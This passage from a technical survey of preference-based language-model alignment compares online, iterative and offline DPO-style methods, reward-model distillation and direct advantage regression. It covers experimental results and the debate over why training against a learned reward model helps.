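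The loop lets the policy correct itself. Suppose the policy starts to favour a response that no annotator has seen. When that response reaches a probability of 10%, about 18% of the sampled pairs will compare it with a different response. If it is worse, training on the labels will lower its probability. This correction works best early on. At a probability of 97%, only about 6% of pairs would compare it with a different response, and nearly all the rest would show the annotator the same response twice.

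The policy can still learn to exploit the annotator's mistakes, so the quality of the labels matters as much as before. A choice between two responses also doesn't show how much better one is. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead asks the annotator model for a score and uses it to weight supervised training on the policy's own responses. In the paper's experiments, AI scores agreed with human judgements more often than AI choices did, and the method beat OAIF in evaluations by GPT-4-Turbo and on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations.

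### How often to sample, and what to stay close to

OAIF is fully online because every update uses responses from the current policy. Iterative training, often called iterative DPO, is a compromise between this and training on a fixed dataset. A developer samples a large batch of responses, has them labelled, trains on them for many steps, and then samples again. This suits human annotators better because they can work through a batch at a time.

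Xu and colleagues compared these schedules using Gemma-2B and a reward model as a simulated annotator. Each schedule used the same total number of preference pairs, and their offline runs used responses from the supervised model that training started from. They also changed the reference policy. Most online methods keep the original supervised model as the reference throughout. Their method, BPO, replaces it with whichever version of the policy generated the current data. The table gives win rates against human-written reference texts, averaged over summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness:

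| Loss | Fixed data | Fully online, fixed reference | Fully online, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.2% | 88.3% | 93.6% |
| IPO | 80.1% | 90.9% | 93.7% |
| SLiC | 82.6% | 89.3% | 92.8% |

Fresh data helped with every loss, and updating the reference model helped further. Even one extra round of labelling made a large difference. With the pairs split between two rounds, BPO with the DPO loss raised the win rate on summaries from 72.0% to 80.2%, above the 77.2% of fully online DPO with a fixed reference. On helpfulness, the win rate rose from 82.2% to 89.1%, close to the 90.6% of fully online DPO.

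Xu and colleagues attribute BPO's gain to staying close to the policy that generated the data. To test whether a better reference model could explain the gain instead, they gave online DPO a fixed reference that they had already trained to convergence with BPO. Online DPO still did worse than BPO.

Each time the reference is reset to the current policy, the gap between the log-ratios returns to zero. In the fully online version this happens at every step, so the three losses push the probability of the preferred response up and that of the other down in the same way, differing only in strength. This may be why their final results are within a point of each other. With a moving reference, β also no longer limits how far the policy can drift from the original model.

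Training was also less stable. With a single adapter, BPO deteriorated early on. Training five adapters and merging them fixed the problem, but using a slowly updated average of the policy as the reference did not. The size of BPO's advantage is uncertain because the same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so a policy that learned to exploit that model's errors would have a higher win rate.

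### Why fresh responses help

In those experiments the annotator supplied new information about each fresh response. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed that advantage in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They adapted the set-up of Gao and colleagues, using an 11-billion-parameter "golden" model in place of human annotators to relabel four public preference datasets. Offline runs trained a policy directly on these pairs. Online runs used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled fresh responses from the policy. All runs used the IPO loss, and the policy and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters.

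The online runs still did better. Win rates rose and then fell with KL divergence for both methods, but the online policies were generally better at the same divergence and had a higher peak on all four datasets. The lead was largest on summarisation and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues had searched over settings for the offline runs and used one fixed configuration online, so tuning doesn't explain the result. They then tested five possible explanations:

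| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Save the pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on chat |
| Offline responses are of poor quality | Train offline on responses from the final online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Compare each policy's accuracy on pairs with its win rate | Little relation between the two |
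| The loss causes trouble by pushing responses down | Train only on the preferred response in each pair | Gap remains, except on chat |
| The policy is too small | Use policies of up to 11 billion parameters | Gap narrows slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Training offline on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the policy receives the same updates in the same sequence. Shuffling keeps every response and label and changes only when the policy sees them. A little shuffling did no harm, but a lot made performance much worse. So on most of the datasets, the data had to contain the right responses, and the policy also had to see comparisons of responses close to those it was currently producing.

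The test of response quality fits this account. Responses from the final online policy were excellent, but the starting policy would rarely have produced them, and learning to rank them did little to improve its own answers. In another experiment, offline training did better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. A larger quality gap between the two responses did not help by itself. These results conflict with the theory behind offline methods, which predicts that training will improve on whichever policy generated the data. Tang and colleagues suspect that the prediction fails because it assumes the data could include every possible response.

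Online policies gave better answers than offline policies, even though they ranked slightly below 50% of the fixed pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 70% for offline policies. An offline policy can rank a pair correctly by making both responses unlikely, which does little to determine what it writes instead.

Coverage may matter more in other conditions. When Tang and colleagues trained only on preferred responses, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, shuffled data also closed much of the gap on two of the three tasks. Timing may therefore matter less for today's much larger models. But a developer can't get the shuffled dataset without first doing an online run.

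### Where repeated rounds lead

Fresh sampling affects more than how quickly a policy learns. It can change which policy the loss favours. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses this for IPO, first for a single round of training and then for many. Let p(y) be the chance that response y beats a response drawn from the sampling distribution. The best policy under IPO is then proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(p(y) / β)

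In another three-response example, annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. If the data contain all three equally often, p is 0.57 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C. IPO ranks B first because B beats C so often, even though A beats both of the others. With a uniform reference and β at 0.1, the policy gives A a probability of 0.40, B 0.56 and C 0.04.

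When this policy generates the data for a second round, C hardly ever appears, so B loses its easy wins over C and A becomes the most probable, at 0.68. If the reference stays uniform, the probabilities settle over further rounds at about 0.63 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.07 for C. If each round uses the latest policy as its reference, A's advantage accumulates and its probability passes 0.99 after seven rounds.

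The paper proves that no single sampling distribution makes IPO rank the overall winner first for every possible set of preferences, but for any preferences that have such a winner, some distribution does. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, IPO ranks the responses correctly however they are sampled, though sampling more from the better responses can widen the differences between them. Under the same model, DPO's ideal solution doesn't depend on how often each pair appears, because one set of rewards fits every comparison. This no longer holds when preferences depart from the model.

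Over many rounds, a fully moving reference drives the policy towards a single response if the preferences rank the responses consistently and are stronger between responses further apart in the ranking. Keeping part of the reference fixed prevents complete collapse, but a low β or heavy use of fresh samples can still bring the policy close to it. If the preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. With a fixed uniform reference and only fresh samples, the paper's condition implies that the policy keeps cycling whenever β is below about 0.17. With a fully moving reference, it cycles at any β. The paper finds the same kinds of failure for DPO.

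These results describe idealised training, in which each round uses exact preference probabilities and continues until the policy reaches the optimum, whereas OAIF takes one small step between samples. The experiments apply the same equations to sets of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, and don't train a language model. They include 4,924 sets with a consistent order and 118 with cycles. The cycles arose after the researchers chose at random which quality to compare for each pair, so their number doesn't reliably indicate how often real annotators' preferences form cycles.

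If online training becomes unstable, the conditions suggest raising β, keeping the reference partly fixed, or mixing older responses with fresh ones. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models Through Online Preference Optimisation* had already introduced a version of IPO with mixed sampling, called IPO-MD, in 2024. The analysis is also relevant to BPO's strong results, which came from runs of at most 625 steps. Xu and colleagues measured BPO's win rate, which could be high even if the policy was starting to give everyone the same answer.

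## Training the policy on pairs labelled by a learned reward model

In OAIF, a general-purpose language model labels the fresh pairs. A reward model trained on human comparisons can label them instead, leaving the direct loss with only the policy to update. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, describe the common form of this arrangement, which is a version of iterative DPO:

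| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Errors passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the reward model | Pairs with human labels | A score for any response | Noise and bias in the labels, poor scores for unfamiliar text |
| Sample | Unlabelled prompts | Several responses per prompt | Good responses that the policy rarely produces are missing |
| Rank | Responses and their scores | The best and worst response, as a pair | Overrated responses count as preferred |
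| Update | Pairs and the reference policy | A new policy | The policy produces more of what the reward model overrates |

Each round repeats the last three steps, usually with new prompts. The reward model's labels add no information about human preferences beyond what its training data contained, but they can make the policy's task easier.

Suppose the policy gives four responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them 2.1, 1.9, 0.4 and −0.6. The first and last form the pair. The DPO loss uses neither the scores nor the two middle responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 2.7 means that annotators would prefer the first response to the last 94% of the time, but DPO treats the label as certain.

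### Which responses to pair

Sampling more responses makes the label more reliable if the reward model's errors are random. Suppose response quality and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with the same spread. With two responses, the one with the higher score is actually better 75% of the time. With eight, the top-scoring response is better than the bottom-scoring one about 96% of the time. Extra samples don't help with a consistent error. If the reward model scores long responses too highly, the top-scoring response tends to get longer as the number of samples grows.

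A handful of samples per prompt is usually enough. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier work in which five gave large gains. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) recommends choosing the preferred response from all the samples and using the lowest-scoring of a random five as the rejected one. In its experiments, rejected responses about two standard deviations below the mean score worked best. The lowest of five only roughly approximates this, since for a normal distribution it is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean.

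Researchers disagree about why such pairs work. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open Swiss models, cites a comparison in which pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one worked better than several other ways of choosing pairs. It attributes the benefit to the gap in quality between the two responses. But *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found no steady trend in performance when it kept the best response as the preferred one and varied the quality of the rejected one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* also found that better preferred responses gave better policies. The evidence therefore supports choosing a good preferred response more strongly than choosing the worst possible rejected one.

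### How errors spread

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the original labels are bad. They relabelled a public dialogue dataset with a "golden" reward model, which also judged the results, and then flipped some of the labels. The policy and the learned reward model both started from the same supervised version of Pythia-2.8B. The table gives win rates against that starting model:

| Labels flipped | DPO on the original pairs | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
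|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 53.0% | 78.0% | 84.3% |
| 30% | 66.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% | 67.2% |
| 45% | 52.1% | 24.4% | 18.7% | 16.8% |

With 45% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO ended up about as good as the starting model, while iterative DPO got worse in every round. The reward model had learned very little but still produced hard labels, which DPO treated as no less certain than labels from an accurate model.

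Labels are not usually this noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 73% of the time, as expected if each pair had a right answer and each labeller got it wrong about 16% of the time. The experiment also flipped labels at random, whereas real annotators may share a bias. A reward model can learn that bias and pass it on while still appearing accurate.

### Keeping the size of each preference

A reward model's scores show how strongly it prefers one response, and some methods pass this on to the policy. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, fit the policy's implicit rewards to the reward model's scores. For any two responses y₁ and y₂, their loss is

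L_distill = E[(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βρ)²]

where ρ is the log-ratio of y₁ minus that of y₂. The loss is lowest when the gap equals the difference in reward divided by β. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 2.7 gives a target of 27, and a difference of 0.2 gives a target of 2. Ordinary DPO would keep widening both gaps without limit, and IPO would aim for 5 in both cases.

The pairs need no preference labels, so a developer can use as many as the budget allows. The reward model can score them all before training starts, and scoring is much faster than generating text. Fisch and colleagues prove that the loss leads to the best policy for the KL-penalised objective, whatever the form of the reward, but their proof assumes that the pairs cover every possible response, which no real dataset does.

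Another option is to keep the DPO loss but replace the hard label with the reward model's probability p that the first response wins:

L_soft = −E[p · log σ(βρ) + (1 − p) · log σ(−βρ)]

If p comes from a Bradley-Terry reward model, this loss has the same target gap as distillation. The squared loss corrects large errors more strongly. Zhang and colleagues' method, DP3O, mixes soft and hard labels on the original pairs and samples no new responses. With clean labels, it won 82.7% of comparisons with the starting model, versus 79.5% for distillation and 78.6% for DPO. Zhang and colleagues call its performance comparable to iterative DPO's. That is fair for comparisons with the starting model, but against the dataset's preferred responses, DP3O won 53.2% of the time and iterative DPO 61.1%. Soft labels were much safer when the data were bad. With 45% of labels flipped, DP3O still won 54.2% of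 comparisons with the starting model.

### Allowing for several reward models

A policy fitted to one reward model inherits that model's mistakes. Fisch and colleagues therefore also train against a set of plausible reward models r₁, …, r_k and look for the policy that maximises

min over i of { E_π[r_i] − E_π_ref[r_i] } − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A policy does well here only if every reward model in the set scores it higher than the reference policy. Subtracting the reference policy's average score removes constant differences between the reward models.

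Fisch and colleagues turn this objective into a supervised loss. For a single reward model r_i, the best achievable value of the objective is β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_i), where π_i is the best policy for r_i, so they look for the π_i closest to the reference. This is exact only if the set of reward models also includes averages of its members. For example, if the reference gives responses A and B equal probability, and one reward model favours A by 2 points while the other favours B by 2, the most cautious policy is the reference itself, which is not the best policy for either reward model. In practice, they use the lowest distillation loss among the reward models on each batch, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference.

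The method was tested on Reddit summaries with a deliberate length bias. An "oracle" reward model relabelled the data and scored the longer summary higher in 61% of cases. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, selected so that the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The ensemble had five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length preference.

When longer summaries were preferred half the time or less, every method that used distillation beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When longer summaries were preferred more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. The ensemble's success depended on its design, since the researchers knew about the length bias and chose reward models that differed in how strongly they had it. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single training run brought no gain.

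The benefits nearly disappear on ordinary data. On a helpfulness dataset with no added bias, the ensemble method beat DPO in 49.7% of comparisons, lost 46.9% and tied the rest. Single-model distillation won 48.2% and lost the same share. Zhang and colleagues' larger experiments also gave mixed results. On AlpacaEval 2, distillation's length-corrected score was 16.6% to DPO's 15.1% with Mistral-7B, but 17.3% to DPO's 18.2% with Llama-3-8B. Distillation is therefore mainly useful when a developer has reason to distrust the labels.

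### Direct advantage regression

Direct advantage regression (DAR), the score-based alternative to OAIF, does without pairs and can also take its scores from a reward model. The policy samples several responses to each prompt. A response's advantage, A, is its score minus the average for that prompt, rescaled across the batch. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, extend the 2025 method and derive it from an objective with two KL penalties. One keeps the new policy near the original reference, and the other keeps it near the current policy, π_t. The best policy for this objective is proportional to

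π_ref(y | x)^α · π_t(y | x)^(1−α) · exp(A / β)

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the original reference counts. To move towards this policy, DAR runs supervised training on the sampled responses and multiplies the loss on each one by

w = (π_ref(y | x) / π_t(y | x))^α · exp(A / β)

The first factor reduces the weight of responses that are much more likely than under the reference, and the second increases the weight of responses with high scores. A cap prevents a few responses from dominating the update. Every weight is positive, so this loss, unlike the pairwise losses, never directly lowers a response's probability.

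In the 2025 tests, He and colleagues got the best results with β equivalent to 0.05 and a cap of 20. At these settings, the weights act almost like a filter. If a response's probability hasn't changed, it reaches the cap at 0.15 standard deviations above average and gets a weight of 0.05 at 0.15 below. With α at 0.1, a response that is now 1,000 times as likely as under the reference loses only half its weight.

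The 2026 experiments trained Qwen2-7B with a larger Qwen model as the annotator and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The win rates are against the starting model, and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a policy-gradient method that also compares each score with the average for its prompt:

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
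| Online DPO | 78.5% | 88.9% | 83.6% |
| Online SLiC | 78.3% | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% |

DAR has a large lead only on summaries, and a simpler method nearly matched it there. In the 2025 experiments, supervised training on only the best of several sampled responses won 98.1% of the time on summaries, but its summaries averaged 409 characters, compared with 250 for DAR. On helpfulness, the simpler method was about four points behind DAR.

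The comparison between DAR and the direct losses also varies both the training method and the labels, because DAR learned from the annotator's scores, while the direct losses learned from its choices, which were less accurate. On harmlessness, for example, the scores agreed with human preferences 73.9% of the time and the choices 67.2%.

One experiment by He and colleagues used a reward model trained on human labels, and the gains were smaller. On AlpacaEval 2, DAR's length-controlled win rate against its starting model was 54.2%, compared with 50.5% for GRPO and 49.8% for supervised training on the best responses. The comparison did not include direct losses. The researchers also found that setting α to 0, which removes the original reference, led to needlessly long answers, 8% of which did not end properly.

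### Recipes in recent open models

Three technical reports from 2026 describe direct losses in full training pipelines: *Apertus 1.5*, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* on a family of Japanese models, and *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues) on small models from Mistral.

| Report | Responses per prompt | Labeller | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | 4, from the supervised model | gpt-oss-120b, with written criteria | Best and worst, for DPO |
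| *Apertus 1.5*, 8B | 12, from the current policy | Qwen3.6-27B, scoring helpfulness | Best and worst, for online DPO |
| *Apertus 1.5*, 70B | First a fixed set from a pool of 24 models, then 8 from the current policy | Qwen3-235B, then Qwen3.6-27B | Best and worst, for offline and then online DPO |
| *Ministral 3* | 2, from the current policy | Reward model that compares two responses | Win probabilities, for online DPO |

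The LLM-jp-4 and Apertus pipelines do not train a reward model on human comparisons. General-purpose language models score the responses instead, so human preferences affect the scores only through the training of those models. The LLM-jp-4 team also discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to reduce length bias.

The Apertus team found that online DPO alone made the 70B model's answers short and brittle, so they trained it on 245,898 fixed pairs before online DPO. Preference training raised the average score on their development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8B model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70B model. These figures only compare each model before and after preference training, so they don't show whether a policy-gradient method would have done better with the same judge.

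Mistral trained its reward model to predict which of two responses is preferred, and recalibrated its probabilities before using them as soft labels. A response that fell into an endless loop automatically lost. Mistral applied online DPO after GRPO to the versions of Ministral 3 that reason at length before answering. Online DPO substantially improved the 8B and 14B models on chat benchmarks. The 3B model showed no significant gain on public benchmarks but did better in Mistral's internal human evaluations. Apertus also went through reinforcement learning before DPO. Both projects used reinforcement learning for tasks such as mathematics and code, and the direct loss then improved general answers.

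### What separation allows and what it costs

Once a reward model exists, labelling a pair requires only computation. In the Apertus team's online run for the 8B model, the judge scored about 2.9 million responses to 242,688 prompts without any new human labels. The reward model can also be much larger than the policy. He and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to train a policy a tenth of that size, whereas DPO's implicit reward always comes from a model the same size as the policy.

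Developers can test a separate reward model before any policy learns from it. The Apertus team replaced their 235-billion-parameter judge with a 27-billion-parameter one for online training after the smaller model did at least as well on outside preference benchmarks. *WildReward* (2026) recommends testing the reward model more directly, by running online DPO with it and evaluating the resulting policy. Its own reward model learned from users' conversations with chatbots, without preference pairs. Online DPO improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more with this model than with ArmoRM, an existing reward model.

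After training, a reward model can also choose among several answers to a user's question. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 answers scores about 1.8 standard deviations above the policy's average, though some of that advantage is error in the scores. *BEACON* (2025) reduces the amount of sampling by using the scores to decide when to stop. When used to build DPO pairs, it draws 3 to 16 responses per prompt.

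Generating and scoring responses takes up much of the compute. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Pythia-2.8B, DPO took 0.92 hours, distillation 1.54 and iterative DPO 2.67. Distillation was faster than iterative DPO because it reused the original responses. At larger scale, judging took up 8 of the 24 compute nodes in the online run for Apertus 8B, and 16 of 144 for the 70B model.

As the policy drifts away from the labelled responses, developers may also have to collect new human labels and retrain the reward model, which brings back some of the expense the reward model was meant to avoid. They can train the policy on a mixture of human and model labels, as Liu and colleagues did with SEA in 2024.

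## Why a separate reward model can help when it adds no information

Iterative DPO involves more steps than training directly on the human-labelled pairs. The reward model captures those pairs imperfectly, and the fresh responses come from the policy, so neither adds information about people's preferences and the extra steps seem wasteful. This is an example of the data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory that processing a dataset cannot increase the information it contains about its source.

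Yet learning a reward model first, then using it to train the policy, often produces better policies. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) investigate why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Two familiar explanations don't easily apply to language models. In robotics, a learner benefits from acting because it sees its own mistakes and learns to recover from them, but a language model normally can't delete a token it has written. The classical argument for learning rewards first assumes that the reward model comes from a simpler family of functions than the policy, but developers commonly use reward models at least as large as the policy.

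### When both routes give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues first prove that under ideal conditions the detour changes nothing. Their simplest case has no reference policy. Any policy defines a token-wise reward, which is the log-probability it gives to a response, summed over the tokens. An ordinary reward model scores the whole response at once. Suppose that the two networks can express exactly the same set of reward functions, and that training always finds the best fit. The proof then takes three steps:

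1. Fitting the reward model and fitting the policy minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss over the same set of functions. The best reward function r̂ is therefore log π̂, where π̂ is the best-fitting policy.
2. The second stage looks for the policy with the highest average reward plus entropy, a measure of how spread out its responses are. (Entropy stands in for the KL penalty here.) That policy is proportional to exp(r̂).
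3. Since exp(log π̂) is just π̂, the second stage returns the policy that direct training would have found.

Another theorem restores the reference policy and compares two-stage training with DPO. It also assumes realisability, meaning that the policy network can represent the policies that would minimise the loss if their form were unrestricted. The best DPO policy and the policy that the second stage finds with a KL penalty are then both proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂). For example, suppose annotators choose response A over B 75% of the time, the reference policy makes them equally likely, and β is 1. The reward model learns a difference of log 3, or about 1.1, and the second stage turns this into probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. DPO's loss is lowest when the gap between the log-ratios is also log 3, which gives the same probabilities.

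Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already proved this equivalence for unrestricted policies and rewards. The theorem without a reference policy also covers policy and reward networks of limited capacity, as long as both have the same limits. Neither theorem requires good coverage.

The theorems establish only that both routes have the same set of solutions, so the two can still end up with different ones. Many functions can fit a finite dataset equally well, and which one gradient descent reaches may depend on what the network is learning to output. Real training also stops well short of an exact optimum, often after one pass through the data.

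### The same loss on different pairs

Swamy and colleagues tested whether the equivalence holds in practice by training Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. In one arm, they ran DPO on about 93,000 human-labelled pairs. In the other, they used those pairs to train a reward model, which started from the same supervised model as the policy. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new pair for DPO.

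Both arms used the same DPO loss and settings, so the comparison isn't confounded by a change of algorithm, as most comparisons of DPO with PPO are. The size of the reward model's scores can't have helped either, because DPO receives only the labels. The paper calls the second arm online DPO, but the policy wrote all its summaries in one batch before training, so this arm is a single round of iterative DPO.

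GPT-4o compared each policy's summaries of 600 posts with human-written ones. The win rates are averages over three random seeds:

| Training | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| DPO on reward-model pairs | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs, then on reward-model pairs | 59.3% | 59.4% |

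With the same starting model and the same number of policy updates, the reward-model pairs gave an advantage of about six points at both sizes. With 600 posts, the standard error of one run's win rate is about two points, so an advantage that appears at both sizes is probably real. The small difference between the last two rows for the 2.8B model could easily be noise.

After one pass of DPO on the 1.4B model, a second pass over the human-labelled pairs added 2.5 points, while a pass over reward-model pairs added 9.6. Swamy and colleagues take this to mean that the reward model had learned more from the human labels than the policy had. The change in labels may not explain the whole difference, because the run on reward-model pairs also reset the reference to the DPO policy, and in Xu and colleagues' experiments moving the reference helped by itself.

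### Five other explanations

Tang and colleagues concluded from their shuffling tests that responses close to the policy's current output are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that such responses add no information about preferences. In principle, a developer could compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling. But Swamy and colleagues have no experiment that directly tests this explanation, and their argument has a gap, because two datasets can contain the same information about preferences and still differ in how easily a network learns from them.

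*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) offers a theory of how fresh samples could help. If each batch is large enough, an update produces a policy whose samples cover the target better, which reduces the error of the next update. But that benefit builds up over multiple rounds, whereas the advantage in the Reddit experiment appeared after one round.

Another possible cause is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference, because it constrains the policy only on the responses in its data. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it explains everything, since earlier work found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO closed only part of the gap, and some successful methods have no reference policy. They also point out that both arms used the same regulariser. This argument is weak because the responses in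 the reward-model arm came from the reference policy itself, where the regulariser better approximates the KL penalty.

Redundant fresh pairs might also make it easier to find a good policy, just as extra numbers in a Sudoku grid make the puzzle quicker to solve even when the original numbers already determine the answer. To test this, the researchers added the prompts from the supervised training set, which nearly tripled the number of prompts the policy trained on. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. More redundant data of this kind apparently doesn't help much, although the test varied the number of prompts and not how often the policy was sampled.

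A fourth possible explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data. The human-labelled pairs contain summaries from many different models. Swamy and colleagues replaced them with pairs sampled only from the supervised 1.4B model and labelled by GPT-4o. They expected the reward model's advantage to shrink if it came from variety in the data. DPO on the new pairs reached a win rate of 56.8%. Training that policy further on pairs labelled by a reward model raised the win rate to 65.2%, a gain almost as large as before.

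Starting from the supervised model, however, the reward-model pairs reached only 58.8%. Their advantage over DPO from the same starting point fell from more than six points to two. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because both runs now learned from the supervised model's own summaries and differed mainly in the source of the labels. The result still makes their case against Tang and colleagues harder to argue, because Tang and colleagues would expect the advantage to shrink once the offline responses came from the policy itself.

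The remaining explanation is that separate reward models score unfamiliar responses more accurately than policies do. The researchers trained three kinds of reward on the same human-labelled pairs and measured the likelihood each gave to the labels of held-out pairs. A model that always predicts 50% gets 0.5 on this measure.

| Reward | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
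| Token-wise reward without a reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

The sizes of these differences are hard to interpret. Likelihood depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order, and DPO multiplies its log-ratios by a β of only 0.05. The separate reward model also trained with ten times the learning rate of the other two. In a further test, which depended only on the order of the scores, GPT-4o judged the summary that each reward scored highest among up to 25. With enough summaries to choose from, the three rewards ranked in the same order as they had by likelihood, whether the supervised model or a DPO policy had written the summaries.

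Swamy and colleagues therefore don't reject this explanation, but they consider it incomplete because it doesn't explain why the separate reward model was already better on pairs like those in its training data.

### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Their own hypothesis starts from the generation-verification gap, which means that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Perhaps people judge summaries by a fairly simple rule, while the policy that best satisfies the rule is much more complicated. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions. A reward model could then learn a good approximation of the rule from the available pairs, and the second stage would only have to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO has to search among all the policies its network can express, including many that fit the pairs but aren't optimal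 for any simple reward.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also states this as a theorem. The theorem applies to any subset of simple reward functions, provided the policy network can represent the best policy for each. Two-stage training restricted to those rewards then gives the same result as fitting a policy directly to the preference pairs while allowing only policies that are optimal for those rewards. The researchers know of no practical way to impose that restriction on a direct loss other than learning a simple reward first.

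It may seem odd that a reward can be simpler than its best policy when each determines the other. The difference is that a policy has to choose its tokens one at a time. Suppose a response can begin with the word X or the word Y, and each has four possible endings. Good responses have a reward of 2 and bad ones a reward of 0. One of the endings after X is good, and three of the endings after Y are good. A reward model only has to recognise a good response once it is complete. The best policy under the entropy objective has to begin with Y with probability

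(3e² + 1) / ((3e² + 1) + (e² + 3)) = 0.69

To get this number right, the policy has to account for how many good endings can follow each word. In a real response, every token involves a sum of this kind over an enormous number of continuations. The logarithm of that sum is called a Q-function in reinforcement learning, and a direct loss has to fit it. DPO's identity between rewards and policies restates the problem but doesn't make the policy any simpler to learn.

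The hypothesis depends on how neural networks learn. If two networks are equally flexible, standard learning theory gives no reason to expect learning a reward model to need less data than learning a policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that DPO needs more data than reward learning at the same model scale when the true reward depends on only a few features. But later critics of the generation-verification account point out that the proof uses unusual forms of reward model and an estimation method tailored to the true reward.

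To look for evidence that rewards are simple in this task, Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the reward model that picks the best of several summaries. For policies with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion did about equally well, while a larger policy gave clearly better summaries. This fits the hypothesis, but noise in the labels could also explain why the reward model's size made little difference.

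### Removing the advantage

If the hypothesis is right, reward-model pairs should bring no benefit on a task where checking is as hard as generating. To test this, the researchers changed the summarisation task in two ways to make checking as hard as generating, using the 1.4B model both times.

One version asked for two-word summaries. With so few tokens, the policy has almost no planning to do, and finding the best policy for a reward is nearly trivial. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, labelled them, and supplied the reference summaries. The supervised model won 6.3% of comparisons and DPO won 21.9%. A further round of training on reward-model pairs raised DPO's win rate to 23.2%, a gain of 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 points for full-length summaries.

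That result also counts against the idea that fresh responses are valuable in themselves. The policy had written none of the original pairs, so its own responses should have added a lot. But the result may instead reflect a lack of variety in the samples. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which strongly favours the most likely tokens, so the 25 two-word summaries may often have been nearly identical.

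The other version kept the length unchanged and made the reward more complicated. It scored summaries with ROUGE-L, a metric that measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference. Neither the policy nor the reward model had access to that reference. Judging summaries perfectly would require knowing the reference for every post, and copying that reference would produce a perfect score, so judging and writing are about equally hard. DPO scored 0.354, and a further round with a learned reward model left the score at 0.352. A second pass over the original pairs reached 0.358, so there was still some room to improve.

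The ROUGE-L result is most informative when compared with the result for the GPT-4o labels described earlier. In both experiments, the supervised model wrote the offline summaries and the reward model then ranked new summaries from a DPO policy. This extra round added 8.4 points to the win rate with GPT-4o as the labeller, but nothing with ROUGE-L. Since the responses came from the same kind of source in both cases, their freshness can't by itself explain the difference. The main change was in how hard the labels were to learn, as the hypothesis requires. Still, the advantage would also disappear if the reward model had learned little about its task for any reason, because its labels would be poor.

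All of these experiments used one set of Reddit posts, summaries of at most 53 tokens and policies that are tiny by current standards. Larger models may show a smaller difference. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models trained to judge computer code, compared offline DPO with online GRPO and found that GRPO's lead shrank from 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 at 14 billion. The two methods differ in loss as well as data, so the comparison can't show how the Reddit result would scale, but it is a reason not to assume that a six-point advantage would hold for a much larger policy.

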